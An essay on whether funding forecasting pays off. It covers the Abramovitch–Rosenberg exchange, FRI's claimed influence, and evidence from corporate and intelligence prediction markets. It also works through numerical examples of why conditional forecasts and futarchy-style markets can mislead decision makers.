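One Open Philanthropy grant programme, a request for better tests of AI, has a public link to FRI's work. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive and a co-founder, wrote in a reply to Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had "partially inspired" the request. He said the forecasters expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, and that the experts and superforecasters disagreed about things other than progress on those benchmarks. He added that FRI "were told" this had played a part in the programme's launch.

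Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* dates the call to November 2023. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks for AI agents. It argued that people with different intuitions draw different conclusions from the same thin evidence, and that debate seldom brings them together. A footnote gives the tournament as an example and reports that "participants broadly agreed about the rate at which benchmark performance would improve". Another footnote offers preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic benchmarks "can change people's minds". It contrasts the tournament, in which sceptical and worried experts made the same forecasts for the MATH and MMLU tests, with a later FRI project that brought the two camps together.

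The call's use of the tournament is sound, because if two people agree on how likely each test result is, they can't both expect the result to narrow the gap between their forecasts. Suppose Carla puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and Dev puts it at 2%, and both give AI a 50% chance of passing a certain test. Carla would stay at 20% whatever happened. Dev would go to 4% if AI passed and to 0% if it failed. The gap of 18 points would become 16 or 20, which average 18. This holds for any numbers, because the gap before the test is the average of the two possible gaps afterwards, weighted by the probabilities the two people agree on.

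A test can narrow the gap whether AI passes or fails only if the two disagree about how AI will do on it. Suppose Carla gives AI an 80% chance of passing a harder test, and her forecast would be 24% if it passed and 4% if it failed. Dev gives it a 20% chance, and his forecast would be 8% if it passed and 0.5% if it failed. Their starting forecasts are still 20% and 2%, but the gap now falls from 18 points to 16 if AI passes and to 3.5 if it fails.

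Open Philanthropy described the same goal without numbers. High scores should make a sceptic much more open to the idea that agents could soon automate important professions or cause a catastrophe, and low scores should make a worried expert worry less for the time being. It gave priority to tests that closely measure real-world impact, include some highly consequential tasks, and let scores rise gradually. The hardest tasks should take a human specialist at least a few hours. It expected to pay between $0.3m and $3m per project, and closed the call in July 2024 after making $25m in grants. It opened another call, on capability evaluations, in early 2025.

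This case is graded "cited", and there is good reason to think "consulted" applies too, since the footnotes support the call's central argument and Rosenberg's account fits them. But Rosenberg was repeating what an unnamed source had told him. Open Philanthropy also gave reasons unrelated to the tournament: language models had improved surprisingly fast, and researchers on all sides increasingly agreed that existing benchmarks couldn't settle their dispute. It might well have issued the call without the tournament. The tournament forecasts it relied on were baseline forecasts of test scores, not conditional forecasts, and the useful finding was that the two camps' forecasts matched.

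### The closing of the fund

In early 2026 the Forecasting Fund was preparing to spend more. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered about $8m to $10m for AI systems that make or explain forecasts, and for work on sound reasoning by AI. Coefficient Giving favoured forecasts that could guide action. It wrote that a rise in a candidate's chances from 45% to 60% would have no clear policy implications for most people, whereas a conditional forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax would often be more relevant.

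Applications closed in the first week of February. On 25 February the foundation added a notice that it was winding down the fund. It would still assess the proposals it had received but expected to pay for fewer projects than it had announced. The fund became inactive on 30 March. According to Coefficient Giving, "key forecasting grants" continue through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

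The foundation gave no reason in the notice or on the fund's page. It may have concluded that forecasting had not been worthwhile, or it may only have moved the work to the programmes that would use it. In the second case, applicants with forecasting projects would compete directly with other work on AI, which a commenter on Abramovitch's post thought would make the grants more useful. Abramovitch, who was glad to see the fund close, expected the foundation to go on making at least $5m of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. Another commenter put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9m, so by that figure forecasting could lose two thirds of its money and still fit Abramovitch's prediction.

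### Abramovitch's case against the grants

Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster for about a year on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, and he has made money on real-money markets. He points out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100m on forecasting, a rough figure that includes platforms, software, research and investments in companies.

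His main complaint is that the money went to groups that built platforms and tournaments first and looked for users later. He thinks someone who wants to improve a decision should start with the decision and then see whether a forecast would help. He can point to results from other work, such as hens out of cages, lives saved from malaria, and AI bills that passed or nearly passed, but he knows of very few cases where someone made a demonstrably better decision after a forecast.

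Abramovitch argues that donors who accept many failures for the sake of a few large successes also have to stop paying when the successes don't come. If forecasts were really useful, he would expect most of the money to go to teams of forecasters or to markets on important questions. He suspects that donors keep funding platforms because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

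The foundation's last call for proposals gives his view some support. The foundation said it would be more confident in a proposal if the applicant had experience with high-stakes decision makers or evidence that they wanted the project, but it required neither, so an applicant could have won funding for a forecasting tool that no decision maker had asked for.

Several of the replies accepted part of his case. A grant investigator at Founders Pledge, a charity that has also made forecasting grants, agreed that forecasting's reputation in the movement was better than the evidence justified, but thought a few years was too short to judge it. The investigator thought the main benefit came from producing a forecast, which makes an institution write down its questions and bring its disagreements into the open. On this view, even an ignored forecast could have been worth the money, though this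 would be very hard to test.

A member of the Swift Centre corrected Abramovitch's statement that the centre had received millions in grants, saying that most of its income came from organisations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions. He agreed that funders had spent too much on platforms and research, but drew the opposite conclusion, that they had never properly funded work to put forecasts in front of decision makers. If he is right, the $100m was spent on testing the wrong thing. Another commenter thought that AI companies were paying FRI for forecasts to use in safety planning. Clients paying from their own budgets are better evidence of demand than grants, although a company may also buy a study to reassure regulators.

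### Rosenberg's reply

Rosenberg began by disclosing that he runs an organisation that depends on this kind of funding. Abramovitch replied that people find it hard to believe something if their job depends on not believing it. Rosenberg conceded that forecasting's impact was "far from the dream I've long had for it", and said he was underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters had predicted AI's abilities. He listed "integrating conditional policy forecasts with actual decision-makers' needs" among the big challenges that remain.

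He still thinks conditional forecasts are often the most helpful kind. Decision makers want to know, for example, how much a safeguard would cut the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and he thinks prediction markets have no good way to collect forecasts of a policy's effects. Official reports can also cite a panel of recognised experts more easily than a crowd on a website. He compares FRI with think tanks and with groups that publish data, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure.

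His main defence is that much of FRI's influence is confidential.

| Rosenberg's claim | What an outsider can check | Grade on public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 tournament partly inspired the benchmarks call | The call's footnotes and the $25m in grants | Cited, probably consulted |
| FRI completed research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to inform its grants | He names no grant | Commissioned, on his word |
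| FRI informed AI companies' decisions on their capability policies | He names no company or decision | Consulted, on his word |
| FRI advised senior US national security officials and informed research at US and UK agencies | He names no decision | Consulted, on his word |
| FRI gave presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and other agencies | He names the agencies but no decision | None |
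| Major reports on AI for policymakers cite FRI | The reports | Cited |

Rosenberg makes a stronger claim than "consulted" about the AI companies, saying that FRI believes its work has affected important decisions. His evidence could be excellent, but a forecaster can't easily tell whether a client changed course because of a forecast or just listened politely, and the client may not know either.

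Forecasts can influence decisions without improving them. Abramovitch raised this point about the Swift Centre's work for AI companies, which he thought probably did harm. A forecast that persuades a company that a release is safe changes the company's decision, but improves it only if the forecast is right.

### Weighing evidence that outsiders cannot see

An outsider should give a confidential claim some weight without taking it at face value. For example, an outsider might start at even odds that FRI's work has changed at least one important decision at an AI company or a government agency. If it has, Rosenberg would almost certainly write much as he did, say with 95% probability. If it hasn't, he might honestly write the same thing, say with 60% probability, because clients seldom tell an adviser that they had already made up their minds. His statement therefore multiplies the odds by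 95/60, or about 1.6, and raises the probability from 50% to 61%.

The lack of public confirmation lowers the probability. If a real change of decision would become public 30% of the time, the silence multiplies the odds by 0.7 and brings the probability down to 53%, close to where it started. If it would become public 90% of the time, the probability falls to 14%. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate the two men's main disagreement. Abramovitch assumes that useful forecasts would have left visible results by now, and Rosenberg assumes that they often wouldn't have.

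National security officials rarely explain what they read before deciding, so their silence about forecasts is little evidence that they ignored them. AI companies reveal more. When they explained why they strengthened biological safeguards in 2025, they did not mention the probability of an epidemic, which is slight evidence against a large influence from FRI's forecasts. Open Philanthropy published more of its reasoning than either group, so if forecasts had often redirected its grants, there should be more known examples than the benchmarks call.

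Coefficient Giving has seen more evidence of FRI's influence than the public has. Rosenberg said in a later comment that FRI had mainly shared the details with its funders and had them assess the value of that influence. That is a real check, though the people doing it had chosen to make the grants. Coefficient Giving closed the fund but kept some forecasting grants. An unfavorable assessment would have been a reason to close the fund, and a favorable one a reason to keep some grants. It has not stated its reason or listed the grants it kept, so outsiders can't tell which consideration weighed more.

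FRI also sets targets for how many prominent citations its work receives. Outsiders can easily verify citations, but an organisation that tries to meet such targets may favour striking figures over forecasts that would help someone make a particular decision. TIME's headline about pandemics becoming five times more likely would have counted towards such a target.

Some of the secrecy is avoidable. A company could confirm that it consulted a named forecast before a certain kind of decision, and say whether its plan changed, without revealing the forecast or the plan. An independent person could also read the confidential files and publish only a grade. A researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, offered in the discussion to describe unpublished cases privately to an outside observer.

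The same researcher is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making. A funder could run one by giving conditional forecasts to a random half of its grant reviewers and comparing the two groups' decisions. This would show what similar people decide without the forecast, which the confidential cases do not. It should work for a foundation that assesses hundreds of proposals a year, but not for an AI company that decides once whether a model has crossed a threshold, because there is no second group to compare.

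## Accountability and organisational politics

Adam Siegel, who has sold forecasting software for 20 years, argued in 2026 that a decision maker can receive a forecast, believe it and still ignore it. Replying to Abramovitch, he agreed that few forecasts had led to demonstrably better decisions, but he blamed the organisations that received them.

Siegel founded Inkling Markets in 2006 and Cultivate Labs, the company that built Foretell's website, in 2014. The two companies have worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. By his account, clients left because too few employees took part or because leaders did not use the results, never because the software was inadequate or the predictions were too inaccurate. The two problems are linked, since employees have little reason to make forecasts that their leaders do not use.

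He says he has watched leaders ignore accurate forecasts of product demand, launch dates, budget overruns and competitors' behaviour. Acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake, giving up authority to a process that did not flatter the leadership, or losing some control over the decision.

Siegel has an interest in this explanation, because it doesn't blame his product and his company now sells the remedy he recommends. Clients may also have found it easier to tell him that they couldn't get people to take part than that they didn't trust the numbers. A company that never uses its forecasts has little reason to check them. His record shows only that clients rarely gave poor accuracy as their reason for leaving.

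### Evidence from governments

The best independent evidence comes from US intelligence agencies. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points on world events. It received an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and researchers later found these more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Funding ran out in 2020. One insider estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports.

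Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022) and categorised the obstacles they described.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts | 60% |
| Decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
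| Analysts and officials not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Platforms that were hard to use | 8% |
| Methods that were hard to understand | 8% |

Some of the answers under "bureaucratic politics" match Siegel's account closely. One interviewee thought middle-ranking officials might fear numerical forecasts because the forecasts would leave a record of errors. Another said the market upset the hierarchy by giving a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's. Others said no office was responsible for the market. The National Intelligence Council took it on and then handed it back to the research agency that had helped launch it. That agency decided running a permanent system was not its job.

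The percentages are less precise than they look. They come mainly from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, and many interviewees already had links to forecasting projects. The 48% also complicates Siegel's account, because officials who don't know that a source has a good record aren't ignoring it to avoid blame. One analyst told Samotin and colleagues that he had thought the market was for coworkers who didn't have enough to do.

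Czech institutions have tried getting forecasts from outside government. Czech Priorities' *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* describes a tournament that the think tank ran with Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. Sixteen ministries, departments and other institutions chose topics such as insolvency and the demand for teachers, and helped write most of the 54 questions. An average of 72 people forecast each question, and the institutions received reports that included the forecasters' reasons.

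A few of the institutions acted on the forecasts they received. Czech Priorities cites as examples the redesign of debt relief and a request from Slovakia's finance ministry, which wanted probabilities for unlikely economic outcomes to check its own judgement. Other partners said they had used the forecasts in their policy work, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of it.

Keeping officials involved in forecasting was harder than finding ones willing to try it. Czech Priorities warns that only about a quarter of promising leads last to the end, because officials have other work and forecasting is seldom a priority. This looks more like ordinary overload than fear of blame. However, the evaluation is the organisers' own, and they have a link to Siegel's business, Cultivate Labs, because Czech Priorities ran an earlier tournament on its platform.

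### Evidence from companies

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines markets at Google, Ford and the industrial group Koch. Ford's market forecast weekly car sales with a mean squared error 25% lower than the company expert's, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). The markets at Google and Koch also beat the experts' estimates. These results support Siegel's claim about accuracy, but Ford and Koch used his software and Cowgill had helped to start Google's market.

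Google's first prediction market, Prophit, opened in 2005. Employees bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, and the prices appeared on the home page of its internal website. Google had missed one goal, hiring a senior executive for a new project, for six quarters in a row, and the bets implied it would miss it again. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". He said management had investigated and made hard decisions about the type of candidate it wanted. Google filled the post that quarter.

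So a leader can act on an embarrassing forecast, though in this case six missed deadlines had already made the failure obvious and management had little to lose by fixing it. Ford's best-known example also involved low stakes. In 2011 the company said it had dropped plans for a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in a market on new features. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that this market was too optimistic about features with middling support. Low support could still be a sound reason to reject a feature, because even optimistic traders disliked it.

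The same bias shows how status can affect forecasts. At Google, optimism was strongest about whether projects would finish on time. People working on a project, and their friends, made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success, while knowledgeable colleagues with less at stake tended to bet against them. An AI company that asked only the team building a model whether it was safe to release would lose the correction that such colleagues provide.

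Google's second prediction market, Gleangen, had attracted bets from 15,000 employees by late 2022. Its founder, Schwarz, describes in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* how he tried to get managers to use it. He offered it to the teams that forecast how much computing equipment, power and land Google's data centres would need. An error in these forecasts could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most managers accepted that the market would be more accurate, but accuracy wasn't their priority. Hundreds of people used the existing process, which also determined which parts of the business got scarce capacity. Managers wanted forecasts they could adjust, explain and connect to other systems, and they had little to gain from a smaller error.

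Schwarz puts much of the blame on himself. He had assumed that managers would use good information without being persuaded to, and had not worked out what they needed. His diagnosis differs from Siegel's and suggests an easier remedy, which is to ask clients first what they need.

Gleangen's contest on large language models had the same fault. Schwarz and Google's researchers asked when Google would add them to its products and how large its next model would be. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Schwarz realised that executives would have wanted forecasts about OpenAI and Microsoft. He concluded that forecasts of competitors' progress avoid nearly all the political trouble caused by forecasts of a company's own progress, because they do not reveal who inside the company is failing.

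### Why conditional forecasts are harder to accept

Decision makers may least welcome conditional forecasts of their own options, because these show how much risk each choice adds. A baseline forecast of a 4% chance of a serious AI incident doesn't show how a regulator's decision affects that risk. If the forecasts are 5% if the regulator allows a release and 1% if it orders a delay, anyone can later work out that allowing the release added an estimated four percentage points of risk.

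A forecast is also a poor defence for a decision that turns out badly. An official who follows the usual advice and turns out to be wrong can point to the advisers and the procedure, but one who overrules the advisers because of a 70% forecast will have no one to share the blame if the event doesn't happen. The forecasters can fairly reply that they had allowed a 30% chance of that.

In a made-up example, an incident would cost the public $5bn, and a delay costing $100m would cut the risk of one by four percentage points. That reduction is worth $200m, so the regulator should order the delay. But the regulator also has its own reputation to consider. It would lose 1 unit of reputation from complaints about a delay, 10 from an incident, and 40 from an incident after it had ignored a published warning.

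| Regulator's choice | Expected personal cost, no forecast | Expected personal cost, published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the release | 5% × 10 = 0.5 | 5% × 40 = 2.0 |
| Order the delay | 1 + 1% × 10 = 1.1 | 1 + 1% × 10 = 1.1 |

The regulator would allow the release without a forecast but orders the delay with one, which is better for the public. Yet the forecast raises the regulator's own expected loss from 0.5 to 1.1, so a regulator who anticipates this has a reason not to ask for one. OpenAI's disclosure that forecasters had favoured a further delay to GPT-4 is unusual for this reason, and even OpenAI left out the probabilities.

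The regulator gets little credit for choosing well, either. If 100 regulators in this position ordered a delay, 99 would see no incident, but 95 would have seen none anyway. Nobody could tell which four had prevented an incident, and all 100 would face the complaints.

Ford avoided part of this problem. Traders in its market forecast whether each feature would win enough support if shown to a focus group, and the company then showed every feature to one. Ford could therefore score every forecast, and a manager who relied on the forecasts could show that they were good. A government can sometimes do something similar by trying a rule in a few places first, but it can't observe the results of both releasing and withholding the same model.

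### Procurement and secrecy

Access and procurement are also obstacles. Siegel defends the money spent on reaching the US government, where a supplier needs former senior officials to arrange meetings with people who control budgets. If an agency agrees to buy, contracting takes months and can still fail because the agency has no suitable type of contract. An $8m grant, roughly what INFER received, is not large compared with the cost of making forecasts part of an agency's routine.

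Delay is especially damaging to conditional forecasts, since they are useful only before the decision. If an agency must choose between two rules within three months but needs six to sign a contract, it can't buy a comparison of them in time. The Czech institutions avoided this obstacle because a grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the tournament. But an institution that hasn't paid for a tournament can also drop out without losing anything.

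Decision makers can have an honest reason to discount outside forecasts, because they may know something secret that would change the forecasters' minds. A minister may have read classified reports, for example, or an executive may have seen an unreleased model's test results. Secrecy is also a convenient excuse for ignoring a forecast, and outsiders can't tell whether it is the real reason. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Rosenberg writes that decision makers particularly want forecasts that draw on confidential documents, and he expects AI forecasting systems to make this possible.

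Asking for a conditional forecast also reveals which options an organisation is considering. A company that asks outsiders to compare a March release with one in September tells them that it is considering September.

An organisation that keeps its forecasting in-house has fewer forecasters. Of the 18 people who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion on classification, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both kinds and three wanted only a classified one. A small group can still forecast well. Koch invited 58 employees, of whom 57 took part, and its market was the best calibrated of the three that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. But it forecast commodity prices, economic data and politics, which are mostly public matters.

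Secrecy persists even when a market stays inside one company, because managers also keep information from each other. Before Gleangen, Schwarz showed forecasts of safety measures to a vice-president at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. The vice-president said the forecasts would help divisions share information, but that his division aimed to restrict it. According to Schwarz, Anthropic said in 2024 that it had started an internal market with a "focus on decision-makers", but it has not published any decision that the market informed.

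### Agreeing in advance what a forecast will change

Siegel would like leaders to agree, before they see a forecast, on how it will affect their decision. For the regulator, a delay costing $100m is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a $5bn incident by more than two percentage points (100/5,000). The regulator could announce that rule before asking for the forecasts.

A published policy on how large a gap between conditional forecasts justifies a delay would help protect regulators from blame. A regulator who orders a delay because the gap is four points is following the policy, and needn't admit that an earlier judgement was wrong. The policy would also make it harder for the regulator to dismiss an unwelcome forecast by inventing a higher standard for it.

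There is hardly any evidence that committing in advance to a response works, and Siegel himself lists it among the things that funders have neglected. The closest case in AI is the Future Fund's promise of prizes for arguments that moved its forecasts past stated bounds, but FTX's collapse left the promise untested. Anthropic committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind and later dropped the commitment, which shows the weakness of a promise that an organisation makes to itself. The Future Fund's panel of superforecasters would at least have given outsiders some power to hold the fund to its promise.

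A fixed rule can also distort the forecasts. If forecasters know that a two-point gap triggers a delay, one who dislikes delays can prevent it by moving the gap from 2.1 points to 1.9. The regulator could reduce this risk by using several forecasters who don't know each other's answers, or by promising to reopen the decision, rather than automatically delay, when the gap exceeds two points. The second option is a weaker commitment, but an official is more likely to sign it.

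### Putting forecasts inside a scenario analysis

Siegel's company now presents forecasts as part of a wider written analysis. He argues that senior people think in terms of a few plausible futures and the choices they must make in each, so a figure of 63% on its own means little to them. The analysis also makes a forecast more visible and therefore riskier to ignore. He admits that this approach only partly solves the incentive problem.

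The best evidence comes from a Czech forecast made before the FORPOL tournament. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Czech Priorities asked its forecasters how many refugees would come to the Czech Republic. It used the answers to build two scenarios, 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals, for a study with the research company PAQ Research on how to integrate the refugees. Several ministries used the study to design housing, education and employment programmes. Widely circulated estimates at the time were in the tens of thousands, but more than 430,000 people arrived by the end of the year.

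This success was partly due to the format, but it also helped that ministries urgently needed a number, nobody had staked their reputation on a different one, and the arrival of refugees was not evidence that anyone had failed. Czech Priorities also stresses that the forecast fed into work already under way. When partners chose topics only because they might be useful one day, the forecasts seldom led to action.

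Czech Priorities also found that officials resist putting probabilities in one chapter of a document when the other chapters have none, because it looks inconsistent. It recommends choosing subjects that will have their own report, and adding three to ten pages of reasoning for a handful of questions. Putting respected experts' names on the report did little to increase the partners' own trust in it, but helped when they passed it to other departments, because an official can defend themselves better by citing a known expert than by citing a crowd.

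A minister who reads a report with scenarios of "300,000 or 500,000" doesn't know how likely each one is, and can prepare for whichever suits the budget. Conditional forecasts fit well in this kind of report if it includes the probabilities, for example the chance of a shortage of school places in each scenario, with and without new building.

### Requiring someone to respond

The remaining proposal would require a response to forecasts without dictating the decision. Samotin and colleagues asked their interviewees whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Sixty percent said yes. One thought the rule would stop officials from picking only the analysis they liked as a report moved up the chain of command. Opponents expected analysts to treat it as a formality, or to resent it enough to turn against the forecasts. These are only predictions,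 because the American agencies never adopted such a rule for their prediction market.

A written answer would give outsiders the dated record they need to show that someone consulted a forecast. If OpenAI had been required to give one, it would have had to explain why it rejected the longer delay to GPT-4, as it did for the advice on publicity. But a good explanation protects the person who writes it. In the regulator's example, suppose that recording sensible reasons cuts the blame for ignoring a forecast from 40 units to 20. The expected penalty for allowing the release is then 5% × 20, or 1.0, slightly less than the 1.1 for a delay, so the regulator goes back to ignoring the forecast.

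Someone also has to be given this duty. Ten interviewees would have placed the American forecasting programme in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and eight in the National Intelligence Council, which had already given it up once. Many said that a senior champion mattered most, one with a budget who would ask to see the crowd's forecast in every report, so that analysts had a career reason to include it.

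However, the people who champion a forecasting project may leave. Most of Prophit's founders had left Google by the time it closed in 2011, and Astral Codex Ten reports that nobody really knew what to do with it. Gleangen lasted longer after its founder left in 2022, because by then it had paid staff in Google's behavioural economics team. The Swift Centre is trying a different arrangement in Britain. One of its members said in 2026 that he was about to join an influential decision-making committee on secondment to improve its scenarios and forecasts. He would be present when the committee made decisions, and could presumably see papers that outside forecasters can't.

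## What the numbers mean and how many people stand behind them

Agreeing in advance how to respond to a forecast helps only if the official knows what the forecast measures. A pair of conditional forecasts can be accurate and still mislead the official about what a policy would do.

### How a helpful law can look harmful

In an invented example, a legislature is considering a law on AI safety. There is a 30% chance of a warning incident, meaning an AI accident that alarms the public. The legislature has a 50% chance of passing the law after an incident and a 5% chance otherwise. Without the law, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% after an incident and 1% otherwise. The law halves both chances.

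| What happens | Probability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, law | 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% | 5% |
| Incident, no law | 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% | 10% |
| No incident, law | 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% | 0.5% |
| No incident, no law | 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% | 1% |

The law passes in 18.5% of cases (15% + 3.5%) and fails to pass in the other 81.5%. The two conditional forecasts are therefore

P(catastrophe | law) = (15 × 5% + 3.5 × 0.5%) / 18.5 ≈ 4.1%

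P(catastrophe | no law) = (15 × 10% + 66.5 × 1%) / 81.5 ≈ 2.7%

The law halves the risk in every case, but it appears to raise the risk by about half because the cases with a law are mostly the more dangerous ones. About four fifths of them follow an incident (15 of 18.5), compared with less than a fifth of the cases without a law.

Statisticians write the probability of an outcome if someone takes an action as P(outcome | do(action)), to distinguish it from P(outcome | action). If the legislature passed the law regardless of circumstances, the risk would be 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 0.5%, or 1.85%. If it never passed the law, the risk would be 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 1%, or 3.7%. An official needs these two numbers, which a conditional market doesn't supply. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares the problem to medical statistics. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in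 a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner and richer and smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk a little, if at all.

### Remedies and their costs

**Forecasters could also condition on the circumstances**, giving four numbers instead of two, one for each row of the table. The rows with an incident show 5% against 10%, and the rows without one show 0.5% against 1%, so the benefit of the law is plain. But each further yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number of forecasts, and someone has to identify the circumstances that matter. Those circumstances also have to be settled before the decision. For example, if the law works by making developers report faults sooner, forecasts that hold the speed of reporting fixed will hide its benefit.

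In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies to the critics that the bias depends on new information coming out after traders set a price and before somebody decides. He proposes deciding as soon as the market closes. If the legislature voted then, everyone would already know whether there had been an incident, and the prices would be 5% and 10% or 0.5% and 1%. Hanson would also let people with inside information trade, so that the price reflects what the decision makers know. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a market before each possible date and include "wait" as an option.

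Hanson's rules would suit a company board better than a parliament, which rarely votes on a schedule that works for traders. Outsiders may also be reluctant to bet against a minister's advisers. An official who wants to prepare a law before any incident needs the forecast well before the vote.

Bolton Bailey's coin experiment, which Hanson discusses, shows how far late information can distort a price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Bailey would reveal which it was a day before trading closed, then flip only the coin with the higher price and refund the trades on the other. Anyone who wanted heads and had to choose before the reveal should choose A. But traders bid B far above A, because they would get their money back if B turned out to always land tails. After the reveal, the prices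 were right by the close.

A market on whether an AI model will cause serious harm "if the company releases it" has the same fault when the company plans to release the model only if it passes its final tests. The price then reflects the risk from a model that has passed, so an executive would be badly mistaken to use it as a reason to skip the tests.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* proves that no payment rule will make traders always bid what they believe if the market cancels trades whenever the price ends below a set level. Two traders who disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases expect the same return from every trade, so they offer the same price even though they disagree about the effect of the decision.

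**Some decisions could be made at random.** If a lottery settled one decision in a hundred, and trades counted only in those cases, the prices in the example would be 1.85% and 3.7%, because an incident could not influence the lottery. Hanson accepts this solution too. But voters would have to tolerate a law passed or rejected by lot, and traders would get their stakes back 99 times in 100. A foundation choosing among hundreds of similar grants could manage both problems more easily. It could open a market on each grant and announce that only a few markets, drawn at random, would count, which would let traders use the same money in all of them.

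The easiest remedy is to **ask experts for the effect directly**, as OpenAI did before GPT-4 and Karger and colleagues did in their survey of economists. In the example, a good expert would say that the law halves the risk. But nobody can score the answer. The expert also has to mentally set aside the link between incidents and laws, and readers can't tell from the number alone whether they did.

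### Other distortions of a price

A conditional price can also be a poor estimate of the conditional probability itself.

*Thin trading.* *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used prices from Polymarket, a betting site, to measure how much news events change beliefs. It kept only markets with enough trading, and gave less weight to prices with little trading around them. On the remaining questions, the prices were more accurate than the best language model forecasting on its own, with a Brier score of 0.116 against 0.195. *CruxBench* would probably have left out a market on one clause of an AI bill, where one confident person with a few hundred dollars can set the price.

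A prediction market's price can be far from an event's probability when traders must wait years to be paid. A dollar that arrives in ten years is worth about 68 cents today to someone who can earn 4% a year elsewhere. If an event has a 90% chance of happening within that time, a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth 61 cents to that person, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't is worth 7 cents. The two contracts together cost $1, so the first is worth buying only if its price is below 61 cents, and the second only if the price of the first is above 93 cents. Between those prices the trader has no reason to bet, so the market could show anything from 61% to 93% unless the platform pays interest on stakes.

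*Very small probabilities.* Suppose the price of an event within a year is 1.5 cents and a trader is sure the true chance is 0.3%. The trader can pay 98.5 cents for a contract against the event that is worth 99.7 cents, but the 1.2% gain is less than a bank would pay in interest. In FRI's epidemic study, the baseline forecast was 0.3% and the conditional forecast was 1.5%, so market prices could easily fail to distinguish them.

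*Cancelled trades.* In the example, the law passes only 18.5% of the time, and trades are cancelled if it doesn't. A trader who thinks that the price conditional on the law is four cents too low expects to gain only 0.74 cents per contract (4 × 0.185), and must leave the money in the market until the legislature decides. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* proposes that platforms stop cancelling trades and sell linked shares, one for each combination of decision and outcome. The conditional probability is then a ratio of prices, as in Hanson's example of war and troops. This frees the traders' money but magnifies small pricing errors. A share in "law and catastrophe" should cost 0.77 cents, and all the shares that include the law should cost 18.5 cents in total, which gives a conditional probability of 4.1%. If the "law and catastrophe" share is priced half a cent too high,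 the ratio becomes 6.9%. Linked shares also don't change the selection effect.

Rosenberg adds in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that markets discourage traders from sharing their reasons. An official who sees a price of 4.1% after the law therefore can't learn from it that incidents explain the figure, though a panel's written reasons might mention them.

### When one person sets the forecast

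Polls don't tie up anyone's money, but they often have very few participants. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), opened in July 2025, asked when Anthropic would first report models at Levels 4 and 5, two thresholds on its scale for AI research and development. The page gave 14 August 2027 for Level 4 and 22 February 2028 for Level 5, and showed two forecasters and no comments. Either forecaster could have moved these dates by months, so they are much less precise than they look. Anthropic has since rewritten those thresholds, so the question may never have a clear answer.

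A median limits the effect of one extreme answer only if the other answers are close together. Suppose five forecasters put a risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 40%. The median is 10%, but if the middle forecaster moves to 30%, the median triples to 30%. If the five had said 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, no single person could have moved the median by more than one percentage point. Answers to questions about AI risk are usually spread out, and the AI Pathways workshop averaged five or six forecasters per question.

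Pairs of forecasts are even more fragile. If all five people agree that a safeguard would halve the risk, their forecasts with it are 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 15% and 20%, and the median falls from 10% to 5%. But if the person with the lowest forecast runs out of time and skips the second question, the median of the remaining four answers is 10%, halfway between 5% and 15%. The safeguard then seems to have no effect, though nobody believes that. An organiser can avoid this by calculating each person's change and taking the median of those changes.

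Adding people helps quickly at first and then hardly at all. Part of each forecaster's error is their own, and averaging removes it. The rest they share with everyone who reads the same news and makes the same assumptions. If the individual errors are independent, the typical error of an average of n people is

√(shared² + individual² / n)

If the error that forecasters share and the error particular to each of them are both 7 percentage points, one person's forecast is typically off by 9.9 points, the average of five people's by 7.7 and the average of fifty people's by 7.1. Going from five people to fifty reduces the error by only 0.6 of a point, and adding more people can't bring it below 7.

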